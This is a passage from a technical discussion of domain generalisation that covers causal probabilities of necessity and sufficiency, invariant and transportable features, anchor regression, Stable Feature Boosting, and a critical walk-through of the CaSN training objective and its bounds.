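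Knowing how those causes combine does give an answer. In terms of the model, C is playing, U is bad luck with the revolver and V is poor health. People who would have died anyway still die, and the others die only if they have bad luck. Once we know whether someone would have died without playing, the person's health tells us nothing more about what playing would do. PS is therefore the same in both cities. The trial gives

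PS = (0.175 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 1/6,

as one would expect from a revolver with six chambers. In New York, 5% would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the other 95%, for a total of 20.8%.

Assuming that PN is constant gives a very different prediction. Players in Los Angeles die 17.5 times as often as non-players, and the same ratio in New York would mean that 87.5% of players die. PNS also varies, from 16.5% in Los Angeles to 15.8% in New York, because more people in New York would have died without the game.

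PN, by contrast, carries over when the populations differ only in an independent factor that the outcome requires with or without the cause. Suppose annotators in one collection miss some cats because the pictures are dark, and do so equally often with and without the feature. Then p₁ and p₀ fall by the same proportion, and PN stays the same. Both results agree with Pearl's theorems on independent alternative causes and blocking factors.

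A constant PS or PN is a weaker form of stability than invariance. When v changes, p₁ and p₀ usually both change, but (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) remains equal to 1 − u. If we know how often the label occurs without the feature in the new environment, we can therefore calculate how often it occurs with the feature. In domain generalisation, however, we don't know the first frequency because we have no labelled data from the new environment.

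The roulette calculation also assumes monotonicity, meaning that playing never saves anyone. Without that assumption, but with the same stable response in both cities, Cinelli and Pearl show that the New York death rate would lie between 16.8% and 20.8%. The width of this range depends only on the death rates without the game, so it is narrow when the two populations have similar rates.

A trial in another population can replace the assumption of monotonicity. Suppose that in Chicago 25% of players and 10% of non-players die. Each city's trial gives one equation with two unknowns, which are the share of would-be survivors whom the game kills and the share of people otherwise due to die whom it saves. If both shares are the same in the two cities, the only solution is 1/6 and 0, so monotonicity follows from the data. If only 5% of Chicago's non-players had died, the second share would be −1.03,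 which is impossible, so at least one share would have to differ between the cities.

Cinelli and Pearl tested the method on three trials of vitamin A supplements for children, in which Y = 1 means survival. Two were in Indonesia, in Aceh and West Java, and the third was in Sarlahi, Nepal. They predicted that 96.7% of children in West Java would survive with supplements, using the Aceh trial, West Java's survival rate without supplements and the assumption of monotonicity. The West Java trial found 96.8%. For Sarlahi, they used both Indonesian trials without assuming monotonicity and predicted 98.9%, the same rate as the trial found.

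These predictions are a weaker test than they appear, because survival without supplements was already 95.4% in West Java and 98.5% in Sarlahi. Calculating PS and PNS for each trial from its own counts, assuming monotonicity, is more informative.

| Trial | Survival without vitamin A | Survival with vitamin A | PNS | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aceh | 98.94% | 99.22% | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| West Java | 95.41% | 96.78% | 0.014 | 0.30 |
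| Sarlahi | 98.52% | 98.95% | 0.004 | 0.29 |

PNS is almost five times as high in West Java as in Aceh, while PS hardly varies, as the model predicts when only v differs. However, the estimates are imprecise. Cinelli and Pearl estimate PS from the two Indonesian trials together at 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48.

The model also leaves out causes of death that vitamin A cannot affect. Cinelli and Pearl warn that including them would make PS depend on the population. Suppose the supplement saves 35% of the children who would otherwise die of measles or diarrhoea, and that 2% of all children die of something else. If measles and diarrhoea would kill 5% of the remaining children, the supplement prevents about 25% of all deaths. If they would kill only 1%, it prevents about 12%.

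PS can also change when U and V are not independent, even if the complementary cause is equally common in both populations. Cinelli and Pearl discuss an antibiotic that works only against bacteria with a certain gene, which is equally common in two populations. If patients whose bacteria have the gene also tend to be healthier or sicker in other ways, the gene's frequency among those who would die without treatment can still differ between the populations, and so PS can differ too.

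*Counterfactual Transportability* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a general algorithm for deciding when counterfactual quantities transfer, without assuming any particular equation. If the algorithm fails, transfer is impossible without further assumptions, such as an equation for Y. Medical researchers can sometimes justify such an equation from biology, but comparable knowledge is rare for features that a network learns from pixels.

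### Representations that transfer

The variables C, U and V together determine the label Y, so the relation between all three and Y never changes. If u shifts, a model that uses all three variables is subject only to covariate shift. For a model that uses only C, the probability of the label given C changes. Whether a relation is stable therefore depends on what information the representation keeps.

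Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, study this problem for any function of the input. They call a representation transportable if the training distributions and a selection diagram uniquely determine the label's probability in the new environment given the representation.

Under covariate shift, some representations are not transportable. One of their examples has several binary features whose joint relation to the label is fixed, and a representation that only counts how many are present. The count doesn't record which features are present, so its relation to the label can change when the distribution of the features does. Suppose there are two features, and the label's probability is 0.9 when only the first is present and 0.2 when only the second is. If the first accounts for 80% of the cases with a count of one, the label's probability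 given that count is 0.76. If it accounts for 20%, the probability is 0.34.

A representation can also be transportable without being invariant. Another example from the same paper has four variables, of which only X₁ causes the label. The new environment differs from the first training environment in how X₄ arises and from the second in how X₂ arises. A model can therefore learn from the first how the label and X₂ depend on X₁ and X₃, and from the second how X₄ depends on all the other variables. Combining the two gives the right prediction for the new environment, even though its overall relation between the variables and the label differs from that in either training environment.

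Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested this approach on simulated data. ERM did only slightly better than random guessing, and more data did not help. A model that used only the invariant feature X₁ did better, and with larger samples the combined method did better still. Discarding every unstable feature was therefore unnecessary in this case, but the combined method had the advantage of using information about which mechanisms differed between the environments.

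Without a selection diagram, they prove that a representation is transportable if and only if the label's probability given the representation is the same in every training environment. The theorem relies on two assumptions:

- All environments share the same causal graph, and any mechanism that is the same in every training environment is also the same in the new one.
- Equal probabilities in the training environments reflect the causal structure and are not a coincidence.

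This result supports the usual search for invariant features, but the first assumption is demanding. It allows the new environment to be identical to one of the training environments, which Jalaldoust and Bareinboim note is implausible when, for example, economic data from the United States and China are used to make predictions about India.

Under the same assumptions, if the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are wrong and the share of its negative predictions that are wrong are each constant across the training environments, they keep the same values in the new environment. For the rule based on C, these error rates are (1 − u)(1 − v) and v, respectively. In the covariate-shift example, they stay at 0 and 0.4 while accuracy falls from 0.96 to 0.64, so the guarantee does not extend to overall accuracy.

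The theorem's conditions include neither PN nor PS. Pointy ears pass the test if every cat has them and the share of cats among animals with pointy ears is the same in every training environment. They also pass if no training environment contains a fox, in which case a classifier based on ears makes no errors. If foxes appear later, they violate the assumption that the mechanisms stay the same, and no test on the training data can detect this in advance.

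## What theory says about the cost of keeping only invariant features

Pointy ears and visible feet are each incomplete causes. The other conflict is between stable features and unstable but informative ones, such as the colour of a digit. Discarding the unstable features keeps them from misleading a model, but also loses the information they provide.

### The ceiling on stable features

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) measures, in bits, how uncertain the label Y remains once the features X are known. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best possible predictor assigns to the correct label. For a label with two values, it is 0 if the features determine the label and 1 if both values are equally likely given the features.

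Write X_S for the stable features and X_U for the unstable ones. In any environment e,

H_e(Y | X_S, X_U) = H_e(Y | X_S) − I_e(Y; X_U | X_S).

The last term is the information that the unstable features add about the label once we know the stable ones. It cannot be negative, because a predictor can always ignore an input. Using the unstable features as well as the stable ones therefore never increases uncertainty about the label, and reduces it if the unstable features add any information. Diaz and colleagues describe this as a performance ceiling for predictors that use only stable features. They assume that the unstable features always add information, which makes the inequality strict in every environment. If the stable features are fully informative, the last term is zero and discarding the unstable features loses no information about the label.

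Diaz and colleagues also state that H(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment. This is true in the causal graph they assume, where the environment influences only the unstable features. Invariance alone does not guarantee it, because the distribution of X_S can differ between environments, but the ceiling holds even if H(Y | X_S) varies.

Stricter kinds of invariance can discard more information about the label. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, consider features whose joint distribution with the label is the same in every training environment. Such features carry the same amount of information about the label in each environment, so they can carry no more than the input does in the least informative one. Suppose the scans from two hospitals contain 0.9 bits of information about a diagnosis, and the blurrier scans from a third contain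 0.5. The invariant features then contain at most 0.5 bits, so they lose at least 0.4 bits at each of the first two hospitals, or 0.8 bits in total. Long and colleagues also prove that, in the new environment, using invariant features instead of a richer set adds at least as much error as the label information the invariant features discard, provided that the classifier can make full use of the richer set.

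All these results compare the best predictors for a given environment. To get below the ceiling, a model has to know how the unstable features relate to the label in that environment, and it may not be able to learn this from training data collected elsewhere. Diaz and colleagues conclude that also giving a model the unstable features improves its performance in any environment. The ceiling does not imply this, so the case for their method depends on their experiments with medical scans.

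### An example with two signals

The accuracy lost by keeping only invariant features is easy to calculate for the noisy coloured digits, in which shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is right with frequency q, which varies between environments. Half the digits are labelled "high" and half "low", and given the label, the errors of shape and colour are independent.

Shape and colour are independent given the label, so we can multiply their odds. The odds are 3 to 1 for the label that shape indicates and, at q = 0.9, 9 to 1 for the label that colour indicates. When they agree, which happens for 70% of digits, the odds are 27 to 1, and the shared answer is right 96% of the time. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of colour, which is then right 75% of the time. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.22 bits when they agree and 0.81 bits when they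 disagree, or 0.40 bits on average, compared with 0.81 bits using shape alone.

The most accurate rule uses whichever signal is more reliable, but if q is below 0.25, it predicts the opposite of what colour indicates. Its accuracy is therefore the largest of 0.75, q and 1 − q.

| Colour right, q | Uncertainty from shape alone | Uncertainty from both | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always following colour |
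|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 bits | 0.40 bits | 90% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 bits | 0.72 bits | 75% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 bits | 0.40 bits | 90% | 10% |

At q = 0.7, colour lowers the uncertainty but not the error rate. The model becomes more confident when colour and shape agree and less confident when they disagree, but colour never outweighs shape. A strict gap in bits therefore doesn't always mean a gap in accuracy.

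A model trained at q = 0.9 learns to follow colour, so its accuracy is 10% if q falls to 0.1. Its probabilities are also worse than always answering "50%". The average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label is 2.4 bits for the model, compared with 1 bit for always answering "50%".

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports a simulation of nearly this example. The unstable signal was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test. ERM scored 9.9% in the test and IRM scored 74.9%, about 15 percentage points below the best possible score of 90%.

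### The worst-case defence of invariance

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that using only invariant features is the best choice against an adversary who picks the new environment. For the linear case, they assume the following:

- A set of features S* has the same relation to the target in every training environment.
- This relation also holds in the new environment.
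- The target is a linear function of S* plus noise, and the noise is independent of S* and has the same distribution everywhere.
- Apart from a technical condition on densities, the adversary may choose any distribution that preserves the relation between S* and the target.

Under these conditions, the regression on S* alone minimises the largest expected squared error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also prove a nonlinear version.

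For every permitted environment, the adversary can choose another with the same stable features and targets, but with the remaining features unrelated to both. No predictor can have a lower error there than the stable predictor. The stable predictor has the same error in both environments, so no other predictor can have a smaller worst-case error.

In the two-signal example, the adversary chooses q = 0.5, where no rule scores more than 75%. Shape scores 75% everywhere, so no rule has a better worst case. This is also true if q can only be 0.1 or 0.9. The accuracy of any fixed rule changes linearly with q, so its accuracy at 0.5 is the average of its accuracies at 0.1 and 0.9. That average cannot exceed 75%, so no rule can exceed 75% in both environments. Colour has a better worst case than shape only if q always stays above 0.75 or always stays below 0.25.

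The weak point of this defence is the second condition, which, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress, nobody can test on the training data.

The theorem also doesn't specify which invariant set to use. If the target has the same distribution in every environment, even the empty set is invariant. Always predicting the mean, though useless in practice, then minimises the worst-case error when the relation between the target and every feature may change.

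Keeping only invariant features is harder to justify by average accuracy than by worst-case accuracy. Suppose colour is right 95% of the time in nine environments out of ten and 10% of the time in the tenth. Predicting from colour gives an average accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 75% for shape, although it fails badly in the tenth environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a linear model with an unstable effect Z = cY + noise, where each environment draws its own coefficient c. If c is zero on average, the stable predictor does at least as well on average as a regression on the pooled data. If c has a nonzero average, they can guarantee this only when c varies enough between environments.

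### Anchor regression

Real shifts are rarely arbitrarily large, so *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that protects against shifts up to a chosen size. The method uses an anchor A, an observed variable that creates differences in the data but is not influenced by any of the other variables. The hospital that supplied a scan could be an anchor.

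For a vector of coefficients b, let R = Y − Xᵀb be the prediction error, and let P_A R be the part of the error that the anchor linearly predicts. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²].

If the anchor records the hospital, P_A R is the average error at each hospital. The first term then measures how much errors vary within hospitals, and the second how far the hospital averages are from zero. The tuning parameter γ sets the weight of the second term:

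- With γ = 0, the method ignores differences between hospitals.
- With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares.
- As γ grows, the method pushes the average error at every hospital towards zero. If the anchor influences only the inputs, and does so in enough ways to identify their effects, the coefficients approach the causal ones.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in a linear model this objective equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to √γ times as strong. Choosing γ therefore means choosing how large a shift to prepare for.

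One of their examples has a hidden factor H that influences both the input and the target. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the two noise terms have variance 1:

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but X also carries information about H, so a coefficient above 1 predicts better on the training data. The minimum is at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). If a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t, the mean squared error is (1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1.

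| γ | Coefficient b | Error, t = 0 | Error, t = 1 | Error, t = √5 | Error, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Infinite (causal) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error whatever the shift, but γ = 5 has lower error until the shift reaches about 3.5. Someone who expects shifts no larger than that accepts more error by using the causal coefficient, in return for protection they don't need.

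The guarantee covers only the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If a new hospital differs in a way that the old ones never did, a larger γ does not help. The causal coefficient is not safe against every shift either. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift acts on the hidden factor, an unobserved cause of Y, and so breaks the invariance of X. The causal coefficient then did worse than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 0 or 5, at every size of shift.

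Bühlmann suggests several ways to choose γ. One can decide in advance how strong a shift to expect, or leave out one or more environments at a time and pick the value with the smallest worst-case error on them. If the variables are jointly Gaussian and there is a single anchor, γ corresponds to a quantile of the expected squared error across anchor values. Setting γ to about 3.8 minimises the 95% quantile, which is the level that this error stays below for 95% of anchor values.

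### The stable blanket

Another way to limit the adversary is to assume that only some variables shift, though those may shift by any amount. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses this assumption to decide which features a model can safely keep.

Pfister and colleagues start from the Markov blanket of Y, a set of variables that together contain all the information about Y in the data. In a causal graph without hidden common causes, it consists of the direct causes of Y, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Some of these effects may be unstable because the environment acts on them. The stable blanket is a subset of the Markov blanket that keeps the direct causes but leaves out the unstable effects. They prove that a regression on the stable blanket has the smallest mean squared error among regressions that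 generalise to the unseen environments.

A small model from the same paper illustrates the gain. A cause X₁ has variance 1, Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ = Y + I + noise, where each noise term has variance 1 and the environment sets the value of I. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 1 in every environment.

Suppose I is +1 in one training environment and −1 in the other. Least squares on the pooled data then gives X₂ a weight of 1/3, and the training error falls to 0.67. In a new environment with I = 10, the error is 11.7. In this case X₂ isn't in the stable blanket.

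Now suppose the environment does not act on X₂, so I is always zero. The best weights are 1/2 for each variable, and the error is 0.5 in every environment. X₂ now belongs to the stable blanket, and a model that kept only the cause would double its error for no benefit. In Kostin and colleagues' skin-cancer model, the symptom that behaves the same way in both populations is a feature of this kind.

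The graph is usually unknown, so the stable blanket has to be estimated from data. Pfister and colleagues fit a regression on each subset of the variables and average the results, giving the most weight to regressions that are both accurate and similar across environments. They applied the method to protein levels for 3,939 genes in the livers of mice on low-fat or high-fat diets, with diet as the environment. The target was a gene in the pathway that makes cholesterol. The method selected many of the other genes known to be in that pathway, and separated those with a stable relation to the target from those whose relation changed with diet.

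The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues makes a similar compromise. It tests subsets of features for invariance and, among those that pass, chooses the one with the lowest validation error. If the training environments are identical, every subset passes, so the method uses all the features, whereas invariant causal prediction returns none. It therefore predicts better in familiar environments, but it will also keep any unstable feature whose relation to the target happened not to change across the training environments.

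### More environments, fewer invariant features

Training on more environments helps to expose such features. It also shrinks the set of invariant features, as mentioned at the start. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* expresses this conflict as a single objective. For a representation Z and a set K of training environments, the objective to maximise is

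I(Z; Y) − λ × (sum over all pairs in K of I(Z; D | Y)).

The first term is the information that Z contains about the label. In the penalty, D indicates which of the pair's two environments a case came from, and λ is a positive weight. The penalty for a pair is zero exactly when Z has the same distribution given the label in both environments. Each new environment adds pairs and removes none, so it cannot raise the best attainable value of the objective.

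The main result assumes exact invariance, meaning that the best representation for each set of environments makes every penalty zero. Under this assumption, adding environments to a set cannot increase the information the best representation contains about the label. Any representation that is invariant across the larger set is also invariant across the original one, so adding environments can only rule out representations.

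Suppose that colour in the coloured-digits example is right 90% of the time in environments A and B but 10% of the time in C. Across A and B, colour and shape are both invariant and together provide 0.60 bits of information about the label. Adding C rules out colour, leaving only shape, which provides 0.19 bits, and the best accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. Dropping colour sacrifices useful information if the next environment resembles A, but it protects the model from a feature that is wrong 90% of the time if the next environment resembles C.

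The theorem defines invariance by P(Z | Y), whereas the rest of this discussion uses P(Y | Z). A feature can meet one definition but not the other when class frequencies change, as in the earlier example where the share of cats changed. The theorem also requires the classes to have the same frequencies in each environment. Without this condition, adding an environment where an otherwise rare class is common can increase the information that Z contains about the label.

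In the paper's experiment with a fixed training budget, accuracy in the new environment first rose and then fell as the number of training environments increased. This fits the conflict described above, in which adding environments exposes unstable features but also shrinks the set of usable ones. However, the fixed budget also left less training for each environment, which may have contributed to the fall.

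The proposed solution is a mixture of experts, a model with several sub-networks and a router that sets how much each contributes to a prediction. Each expert learns features that are invariant across only some of the environments, and the router has to use the input to select the right expert. With the coloured digits, it couldn't do this from a single picture, because every combination of shape and colour occurs in all three environments. A collection of pictures gives more information about the environment, because shape and colour agree for 70% of digits in A and B but only 30% in C.

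### Relearning the unstable features

Shape and colour agree at a rate of 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.25 + 0.5q. We can measure this rate without labels and solve for q. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes Stable Feature Boosting, which applies this idea to features that a network learns.

During training, the method learns a stable predictor using a penalty such as IRM's. It also learns a set of unstable features, using a second penalty that discourages dependence between the stable and unstable features once the label is known. It then calibrates the stable predictor so that, for example, 75% of the cases to which it gives a 75% probability have the label.

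In the new environment, the method needs a collection of unlabelled cases. The steps below use the coloured digits with q = 0.1.

1. The stable predictor gives each digit a probability of being high, which is 0.75 or 0.25 depending on its shape. These probabilities serve as provisional labels, or pseudo-labels.
2. The method estimates how reliable the pseudo-labels are from the probabilities themselves. A label drawn at random with these probabilities would be right with frequency 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 in each class. Call these frequencies ε₁ for high digits and ε₀ for low ones.
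3. A new classifier learns to predict the pseudo-labels from colour. For digits in the colour that used to indicate "high", the average pseudo-label is 0.4.
4. The method corrects this figure for the errors in the pseudo-labels:

   P(Y = 1 | X_U) = [P(pseudo-label = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Here that gives (0.4 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.1, the correct value.
5. To combine the two predictions, the method adds their log-odds and subtracts the label's overall log-odds, which are zero when the classes are balanced.

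The combined predictor now predicts the opposite of what colour used to indicate, and it is right 90% of the time. Without step 4, the method would treat 0.4 as the true probability, and colour would be too weak to outweigh shape, so accuracy would stay at 75%. In the simulation described earlier, Stable Feature Boosting scored 89.2%, up from 74.7% before it adapted to the new environment. Retraining the IRM model on its own pseudo-labels left its accuracy at 74.9%.

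### Conditions and failures of the method

Stable Feature Boosting requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label within each environment. This independence makes the pseudo-labels equally reliable for every colour, as step 4 requires. The stable features must also keep the same relation to the label across environments and carry some information about it. If these conditions hold and the classifier in step 3 learns the pseudo-labels correctly, the combined predictor approaches the best possible one for the new environment as the amount of unlabelled data grows. The stable predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance, although a weaker one requires more data.

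A counterexample from the paper shows why independence matters. Suppose a stable feature C and an unstable feature W are independent, and each is present half the time. In one environment, the label is positive when both are present. In another, it is positive when C is present and W is absent. In both environments, the label is positive in half the cases with C and in none without it, and the unlabelled data are identical. But W is necessary for a positive label in the first environment and rules one out in the second, and no method could tell which role W plays without labels.

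This failure affects the incomplete causes discussed earlier, because W has the same role in the first environment as the complementary cause U in the model Y = (C and U) or V. Two causes that jointly produce a label are generally dependent once the label is known, even if they were independent before. In the first environment, for example, a case that has C but not the label must lack W. The method is therefore better suited to handling unstable effects of the label, such as colour, than missing complementary causes.

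Adaptation can improve accuracy even when the condition is violated. In a second simulation, where the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one, adaptation raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. The paper suggests that the violation may have been weak in the test environment, or that some weaker condition is enough.

On the coloured digits, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.0% reached by adapting with true labels. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the experiment used labelled data from the test environment to choose the training settings, as is common practice. Gains were smaller on real images. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added two to three percentage points in each style. On the tumour slides from five hospitals, the method scored 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for both ERM and IRM. It gained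 little there because enforcing stability had not improved on ordinary training.

The method fails more dangerously if the supposedly stable feature changes. Suppose shape is right only 25% of the time in a new environment, while colour is still right 90% of the time. Shape and colour now agree for 30% of digits, as they would if shape were reliable and colour were right only 10% of the time. The method would therefore treat colour as reversed, and its accuracy would be 10%. The unlabelled data cannot reveal the mistake, but a few labelled cases, as in the setting that Kostin and colleagues study, could.

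Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, drop the assumption that some features have a stable relation to the label. They train a separate classifier for each training environment and use unlabelled data from the new environment to weight them. The method gives more weight to classifiers from environments with a similar style, such as a similar habitat in camera-trap pictures. It assumes instead that environments with similar styles have similar relations between features and label. If two environments look alike but colour is related to the label in opposite ways, the weights will favour the wrong classifier.

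## A training objective that asks for both properties

A model that has learned only an incomplete cause, such as a cat's pointy ears, needs a better feature, such as the short mouth. Separating stable features from unstable ones does not provide that feature, and ordinary training may not find it. Yang and colleagues' method, CaSN (Causal Representation of Sufficiency and Necessity), trains a neural network to find features with a high PNS. Wang and Jordan's earlier CAUSAL-REP has a similar aim, but it adds up the logarithm of PNS over the separate dimensions of a representation, while CaSN compares the whole representation with an alternative that a second network generates.

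### The PNS risk

CaSN has three trainable parts:

- An encoder turns an input x into a representation c, which is a list of numbers. More exactly, it produces a normal distribution from which the method draws c.
- A second network turns the same input into a contrasting value c′, another point in the same space.
- A linear classifier predicts the label from c or c′. With two classes, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers, and the sign of the sum is the prediction.

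If c captures a necessary and sufficient cause, the classifier should be right when it receives c and wrong when it receives c′. The PNS risk adds up the two ways of falling short:

R = SF + NC, where

SF = P(the prediction from c is wrong),

NC = P(the prediction from c′ is right).

SF is the ordinary error rate. NC is the new part, and it is high when the classifier does not need the information in c.

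The pointy-ears example shows what NC adds. The rules "cat if the ears are pointy" and "never a cat" are each wrong for 25% of the images, so they have the same ordinary error rate. When c′ reverses the ear shape, the first rule changes every prediction and is right for only 25% of the images, so its PNS risk is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The second rule ignores the ears and is still right for 75%, so its risk is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for visible feet and 0 for the short mouth. The risk is therefore lower for the complete cause than for either incomplete one, but like PNS itself, it is the same for ears and feet.

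### Checking the algebra

Yang and colleagues rewrite the risk with a third quantity, M, the probability that the predictions from c and c′ agree. They state that

R = M + 2 × SF × NC ≤ M + 2 × SF.

The table checks this for a single case with two possible labels.

| Prediction from c | Prediction from c′ | PNS risk, SF + NC | Agreement, M | Upper bound, M + 2 SF | Training objective, M + SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
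| Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The identity holds in every row. It generally fails after averaging, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Suppose a dataset has two images, one in the first row and one in the last. SF and NC are both 0.5, and R is 1. The predictions never agree, so the printed identity gives 0 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With one image in each of the middle rows, R is again 1 but the identity gives 1.5. The proof multiplies the two averages as if errors from c and correct answers from c′ were unrelated across images. The correct statement is

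R = M + 2 × P(c gives the wrong label and c′ the right one).

The upper bound still holds, because it is at least as large as the risk in every row and therefore on average. It also holds with more than two classes, but the identity can then fail even for a single image. For example, if the true label is "cat", c predicts "dog" and c′ predicts "fox", the risk is 1, but the predictions disagree and the identity gives 0.

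Yang and colleagues call M a measure of monotonicity, but it measures something else. Monotonicity rules out contrary cases, which here are those in the last row, where replacing c with c′ corrects a mistake. M counts the middle rows, where the replacement makes no difference. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, give an exact relation that keeps the two apart:

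R = 1 − PNS + V,

where V is the share of contrary cases and PNS is the share in the first row. A risk of zero therefore implies both perfect PNS and monotonicity. Since V can be at most half of R, a low risk also keeps violations rare.

### The min-max objective

The risk depends on which c′ the second network produces. A c′ that always changes the prediction would make any informative feature look necessary, so CaSN trains the second network to find the most unfavourable one. The encoder and the classifier minimise, and the second network maximises,

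M + SF + λ × KL, subject to ‖c − c′‖ > δ.

KL stands for two penalties, one for each network, on the distance between the network's output distribution and a fixed reference distribution, and λ sets their weight. SF does not depend on c′, so the second network is trained to raise M by finding values of c′ that leave the prediction unchanged, while the encoder is trained to produce a representation for which no such values exist.

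This objective includes SF once, whereas the upper bound includes it twice. As the last column of the table shows, M + SF can be smaller than the risk, so minimising it does not minimise an upper bound. But it is always at least half the risk, so bringing it to zero also brings the risk to zero.

The minimum distance δ keeps the second network from choosing a c′ almost identical to c. Yang and colleagues justify it by assuming that representations of different classes always lie more than δ apart, which they call semantic separability. In their tests on synthetic data, a larger δ made the representation follow the necessary and sufficient feature more closely.

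The objective needs the converse of this assumption, that representations more than δ apart belong to different classes. With a linear classifier, this converse never holds over the whole space. Suppose c is a single number, the classifier predicts "cat" when it is positive, and δ = 0.7. For an image with c = 2, changing c to c′ = −1 changes the prediction, but changing it to c′ = 3, which is also more than δ away, does not. Whatever the encoder does, the second network can always move c′ away from the boundary like this. If nothing else restricted the second network, M would be 1 for every representation, and apart from the KL penalties the objective would reduce to the ordinary error rate plus a constant.

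The necessity part of CaSN therefore depends on the other restrictions on the second network. One is its limited training, with a default learning rate a tenth of that used for the encoder and classifier. Another should be its KL penalty, but the printed formula has the wrong sign for this purpose. The second network is trained to maximise the whole expression, including the penalty, and moving away from its reference distribution increases that expression.

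The value of δ is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the representation. Doubling every number in c and c′ and halving the classifier's weights doubles the distances without changing any predictions. Yang and colleagues tune δ, using values from 0.3 to 3 in their image experiments.

### The generalisation bound

Training can reduce the risk only in the environments it has data from. To relate this to a new environment, Yang and colleagues prove that

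R_new ≤ β × (M_train + 2 × SF_train) + η.

Here β is the largest ratio of a case's probability in the new environment to its probability in training. The last term, η, is the probability of encountering a case in the new environment that could not occur in training, multiplied by the worst risk on such cases.

The first term comes from writing the error rate in the new environment as a sum over all kinds of cases, each weighted by its new probability. If no kind of case has become more than β times as common as it was in training, this sum is at most β times the training error rate.

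In the earlier covariate-shift example, cases without the sufficient but unnecessary feature become nine times as common, so β = 9. With a training error of 0.04, the bound on the new error is 9 × 0.04 = 0.36, which equals the actual error. The bound is exact because every error falls in the group that grew the most. If c′ always reverses the feature, the bound is also exact for the PNS risk, which rises from 0.08 to 0.72.

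The calculation does not depend on the feature being a cause. It works equally well for the colour of the digits. When the share of digits with a misleading colour rises from 10% to 90%, they become nine times as common, and the calculation gives 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is again the actual error. This step is a reweighting argument that holds for any representation, so it gives no reason to expect features with a high PNS to transfer better than others with the same training risk.

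Invariance improves the bound. If the label has the same probability given c in both environments, β depends only on how often each input occurs in each one, regardless of its label. With the coloured digits, shape and colour disagree for 30% of digits in training and 70% in the new environment, so β is 7/3 instead of 9. For a model that uses only shape, the bound is 7/3 × 0.25 = 0.58, compared with an actual error of 0.25. However, the theorem assumes this invariance and does not show that training will produce it.

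The term for unseen cases, η, matters most in the situation that motivated the method. If every cat in training shows its feet, a model that relies on feet can have a training error of zero, and the first term then adds nothing to the bound on its error. Only η accounts for its errors on cats without visible feet. If such cats make up 30% of the new images, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 30%, which is true of any model that makes no errors on the other images. The same problem arises when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches, where η covers nearly the whole test set because a sketch has almost no chance of occurring in a collection of photographs.

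In ordinary domain generalisation, nobody can measure β or η, because there are no data from the new environment. If unlabelled data from that environment are available, M can be estimated directly, since it compares two predictions and needs no labels. Then only the error term has to be multiplied by β.

A second theorem bounds the difference between the error on a finite training set and the true error in the training environments. One term of the bound shrinks with more data, but the KL penalty and a constant do not. The proof also produces a 0.5, which the final statement either drops or includes in the constant. Since two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, the bound guarantees little even with unlimited data.

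### Where the causal assumptions enter

The PNS risk measures how a classifier's predictions change, whereas PNS concerns how the label would change. In the earlier example of dogs and grass, suppose half of the photographs have grass. A classifier that predicts "dog" from grass is wrong 15% of the time. If c′ reverses the grass feature, the prediction from c′ is right 15% of the time, so the PNS risk is 0.30. This risk suggests a PNS of 0.70, but the true value is 0. The two values differ because grass is not exogenous.

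The causal content of CaSN must therefore come from its assumptions about exogeneity. Yang and colleagues consider three causal graphs and give a condition for each:

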